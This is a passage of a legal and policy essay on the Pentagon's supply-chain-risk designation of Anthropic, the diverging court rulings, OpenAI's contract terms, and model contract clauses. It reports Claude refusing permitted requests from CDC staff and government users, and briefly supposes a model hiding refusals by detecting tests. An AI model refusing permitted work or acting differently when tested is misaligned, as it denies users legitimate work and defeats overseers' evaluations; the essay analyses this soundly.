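| Was notice after the decision enough? | No | Yes |
| Who won? | Anthropic, on most claims | The Pentagon, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that § 3252 covers covert acts such as planting malicious code, not a company's open insistence on a contract term. Lin also found that the Pentagon had broken its own rules, which require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote the assessment himself while negotiating the contract. Nothing in the record showed that officials had considered milder measures, such as ending the purchase. Lin struck down the designation and the ban on contractors'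 dealings with Anthropic, and stopped most of the agencies in the case from carrying out Trump's order, but left the Pentagon free to buy from someone else.

In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about § 3252. But Katsas wrote that the definition in the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

Suppose a developer trains its next model to refuse to choose human targets and tells the Pentagon so in writing. Under Lin's reading of § 3252, the developer is not a supply-chain risk, because it has hidden nothing and isn't hostile. Under Katsas's reading of § 4713, it could be one, because it has changed the product so that the model won't perform a function the Pentagon wants.

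The courts disagreed only partly because of the statutes. They also differed on why the Pentagon acted, which both had to decide under the First Amendment. Lin relied on Hegseth's attack on Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and on a memo in which Michael complained about the company's hostility in the press. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic had refused a term the department considered essential.

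Lin's explanation better fits the ban on contractors' dealings. A dispute over battlefield use gives the Pentagon no reason to stop a shipbuilder from using Claude in its payroll office, and government lawyers conceded that no statute authorized that ban. Katsas's explanation is more plausible for the narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, although Michael's complaints about the press weaken it there too.

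On April 8, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation during the case. The court contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing military purchases in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic expected the full set of measures to cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

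On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought they would probably agree to, because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can exclude Claude, but civilian agencies can buy it, and GSA renewed its deal with Anthropic in October.

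### What the supplier controls in each new version

Michael first warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a war. Anthropic showed that it can't reach a copy of Claude running on a classified system, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. The government then changed its argument, saying it feared that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model" before delivering it.

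The D.C. Circuit majority accepted this concern. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the court also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) quotes Katsas's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

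The majority is right that a new version can bring new refusals, and the Pentagon would fall behind if it never updated. But the Pentagon decides when to install each version. Before it does, the Pentagon and its cloud providers test the model with prompts that imitate real tasks, so they would easily find a refusal that Anthropic had announced. They might miss a hidden one, especially if the model detected the test, but the government did not claim that its audit of Anthropic's existing technology had found any wrongdoing.

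The same reasoning would apply to any frontier developer. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. OpenAI arguably has more control than Anthropic had, because it can update the classifiers around its model while the military is using it. If the power to reshape a model is enough to justify a designation, a defense secretary can choose which developer to designate. Anthropic calls this "virtually unchecked power" in its petition, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The majority thought the choice belonged to the president and the defense secretary, who have to balance the risks.

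Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so Henderson read it as covering only deliberate, deceptive subversion. Anthropic had enforced its restrictions openly. Her argument is good and conventional, since judges often interpret a word by the words around it. The best reply is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 after using "adversary" in 2010, which suggests that it wanted a broader rule. Henderson also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

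Lin noticed that if officials feared a secretly altered model, as the government now argued, Anthropic could not have reassured them by signing the "all lawful uses" clause. A buyer with that fear needs acceptance tests and control over when a new version goes live, which a supplier's promise about permitted uses does not provide.

### OpenAI's terms and a change in the law

OpenAI announced an expanded deal with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post about Anthropic. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later admitted the company had "rushed" the deal. The published terms allow "any lawful use" and refer to existing rules on autonomous weapons, surveillance, intelligence oversight and the military's role in domestic law enforcement.

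Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some ChatGPT users began a boycott. On March 2, Altman posted an amendment that bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws". OpenAI added that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services.

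The differences between these terms would matter if the government changed its reading of the law. Suppose the Pentagon's lawyers now believe officials need a warrant to build profiles of Americans from phone location records bought from data brokers. A year later, new lawyers read the same statutes and decide officials don't need one.

| Term | Would it still prohibit the profiles? | Main weakness |
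|---|---|---|
| "Any lawful use" | No | The government decides what is lawful |
| Laws "as they exist today" | Probably not | The text is the same, and only the reading has changed |
| No "intentional" domestic surveillance | Perhaps | Officials may describe the purpose differently |
| No use by intelligence agencies | Yes, for those agencies | Another Pentagon office could do the work |
| Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance | Yes, if the profiles count as "mass surveillance" | Anthropic can't see a breach |
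| OpenAI's own safeguards | They could block the work | The Pentagon may call the block a breach |

Citing laws as they stood on a fixed date protects the contract against later changes to their text, but it probably doesn't preserve an old interpretation unless the contract includes one. A supplier that cares about a particular interpretation should write it into the contract as an example, such as "building profiles of Americans from purchased location records counts as domestic surveillance."

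The word "intentionally" could allow officials to describe the task as a search for foreign agents and treat the profiles of Americans as a by-product. Tillipman warns that the word "may swallow the prohibition" unless the contract defines surveillance to include such foreseeable results. The government could also argue that the phrase "consistent with applicable laws" limits the ban to surveillance that is already illegal.

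The exclusion of intelligence agencies is the clearest of OpenAI's written limits. It depends on who is using the system, so a new legal theory about warrants would not change whether it applies.

OpenAI relies most on its "safety stack", the safeguards it runs itself. These could stop a prohibited use immediately, while a lawsuit might take years. But the published terms don't settle whether OpenAI may block a use the Pentagon considers lawful, and Hegseth's January memo suggests that the Pentagon would object. Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions" and hoped that good models would keep the government interested "even if our safety stack annoys them." He also expected at least one rival, presumably xAI, to offer the Pentagon whatever it wanted. So OpenAI's safeguards protect the public only while the company is willing to risk losing the contract.

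### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon argues that voters can remove a president but not a software company. It also argues that a commander can't plan an operation around a tool whose maker may object halfway through, or wait on the phone for an exception. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, criticized Lin in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* for giving too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" created when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon has also said that it doesn't intend to use Claude for the two disputed purposes. The disagreement was therefore mainly about who decides the limits on use.

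This is a good argument for refusing to buy from a supplier that wants a veto, but a much weaker one for punishing that supplier, particularly when it had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another company. "Any lawful use" also offers little protection where the law doesn't yet address what the technology can do.

One of Anthropic's two claims was that Claude isn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. A developer knows a lot about how its model fails, so a buyer should take such a warning seriously. But the claim could become outdated as models improve, so a contract could prohibit this use until an independent tester found, for example, that the system misidentified targets less often than trained soldiers did in the same conditions.

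Anthropic argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". An analyst might once have needed weeks to assemble one person's movements, associates and purchases from scattered records, but a model could do it for millions of people. Better models make this problem worse, so no test result should lift the restriction. Still, the argument is as much political as technical, and it is uncomfortable for a private company to settle it for a whole country. Another company could decide differently, or Anthropic could change its mind.

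Tillipman would settle these questions by law rather than through procurement. A law would bind every supplier and agency, and legislators would have to debate it in public, whereas OpenAI's terms on military surveillance changed through its chief executive's social media posts after a public backlash. Ending a contract is a poor substitute for a law because it comes after the misuse and also removes the model from legitimate work.

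Tillipman is right that Congress should provide the answer, but that may take years, and the executive would still be the first to interpret any new statute. Until Congress acts, a narrow contractual ban is better than none. A supplier and an agency could agree that the ban expires when Congress legislates on the same subject, so that the statute replaces their private agreement.

### When a safeguard is also a defect

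The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, had a milder form of the problem in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its staff's requests. The record doesn't describe the requests, but a CDC scientist could, for example, routinely ask how a pathogen spreads, a question that might be alarming from a stranger. Refusing it may be a sensible protection for most customers but a defect for the CDC. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to enable suitable use.

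Two clauses in the same contract can create this conflict. Suppose one requires a model to refuse at least 96% of cyberattack requests in a safety test, and another permits the military "any lawful use". An authorized cyber team asks the model for code to disable an enemy radar network. If the model refuses such requests, the supplier passes the test but may breach the lawful-use clause. If the supplier removes the refusal for all users, the team gets its code but the model fails the test.

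The contract therefore has to specify which clause prevails, for which users. It might read:

> Schedule A lists what the system shall refuse for each group of users. For those requests, Schedule A prevails over any right of lawful use. For all other lawful requests, the agency may require the supplier to remove a refusal within ten working days. The supplier shall not add a refusal to a version in use without the agency's written consent.

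Schedule A could require the model to refuse 96% of cyberattack requests from ordinary office staff, exempt 40 named members of the cyber team from this rule, and require every version of the model to refuse help with biological weapons. The agency would test the cyber team's version with, for example, 300 requests it must refuse and 200 authorized tasks it must complete. The supplier would then fail if it made the model refuse everything or removed every safeguard.

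The last sentence of the clause addresses the Pentagon's fear of a sudden refusal, but it also stops a supplier from quickly blocking a newly discovered attack. A benefits office can make an exception for emergencies, because a rejected form can be dealt with later. A unit in combat may need to decide for itself when to apply a fix, so its contract could require the supplier to warn a duty officer immediately and have the fix ready for the officer to install.

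The parties also need an orderly way to end the agreement. If the agency wants a new use that the supplier won't accept, either side could terminate, and the supplier would keep the current version running for 180 days under the old limits. Such a period is probably workable, since Hegseth and Trump both allowed about six months for the military to stop using Claude.

A contract can't remove a defense secretary's statutory power to exclude a supplier. The agency's signature on Schedule A would make it harder to claim later that the supplier had manipulated the product against the government's wishes. But the Pentagon worked with Anthropic's two restrictions for about a year before treating them as part of a national security risk, and the D.C. Circuit still ruled in the Pentagon's favor. Unless the full court or Congress narrows the 2018 law, a developer that accepts a strict safety requirement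 for the military takes some risk that a later secretary will use the resulting refusals as a reason to exclude it.
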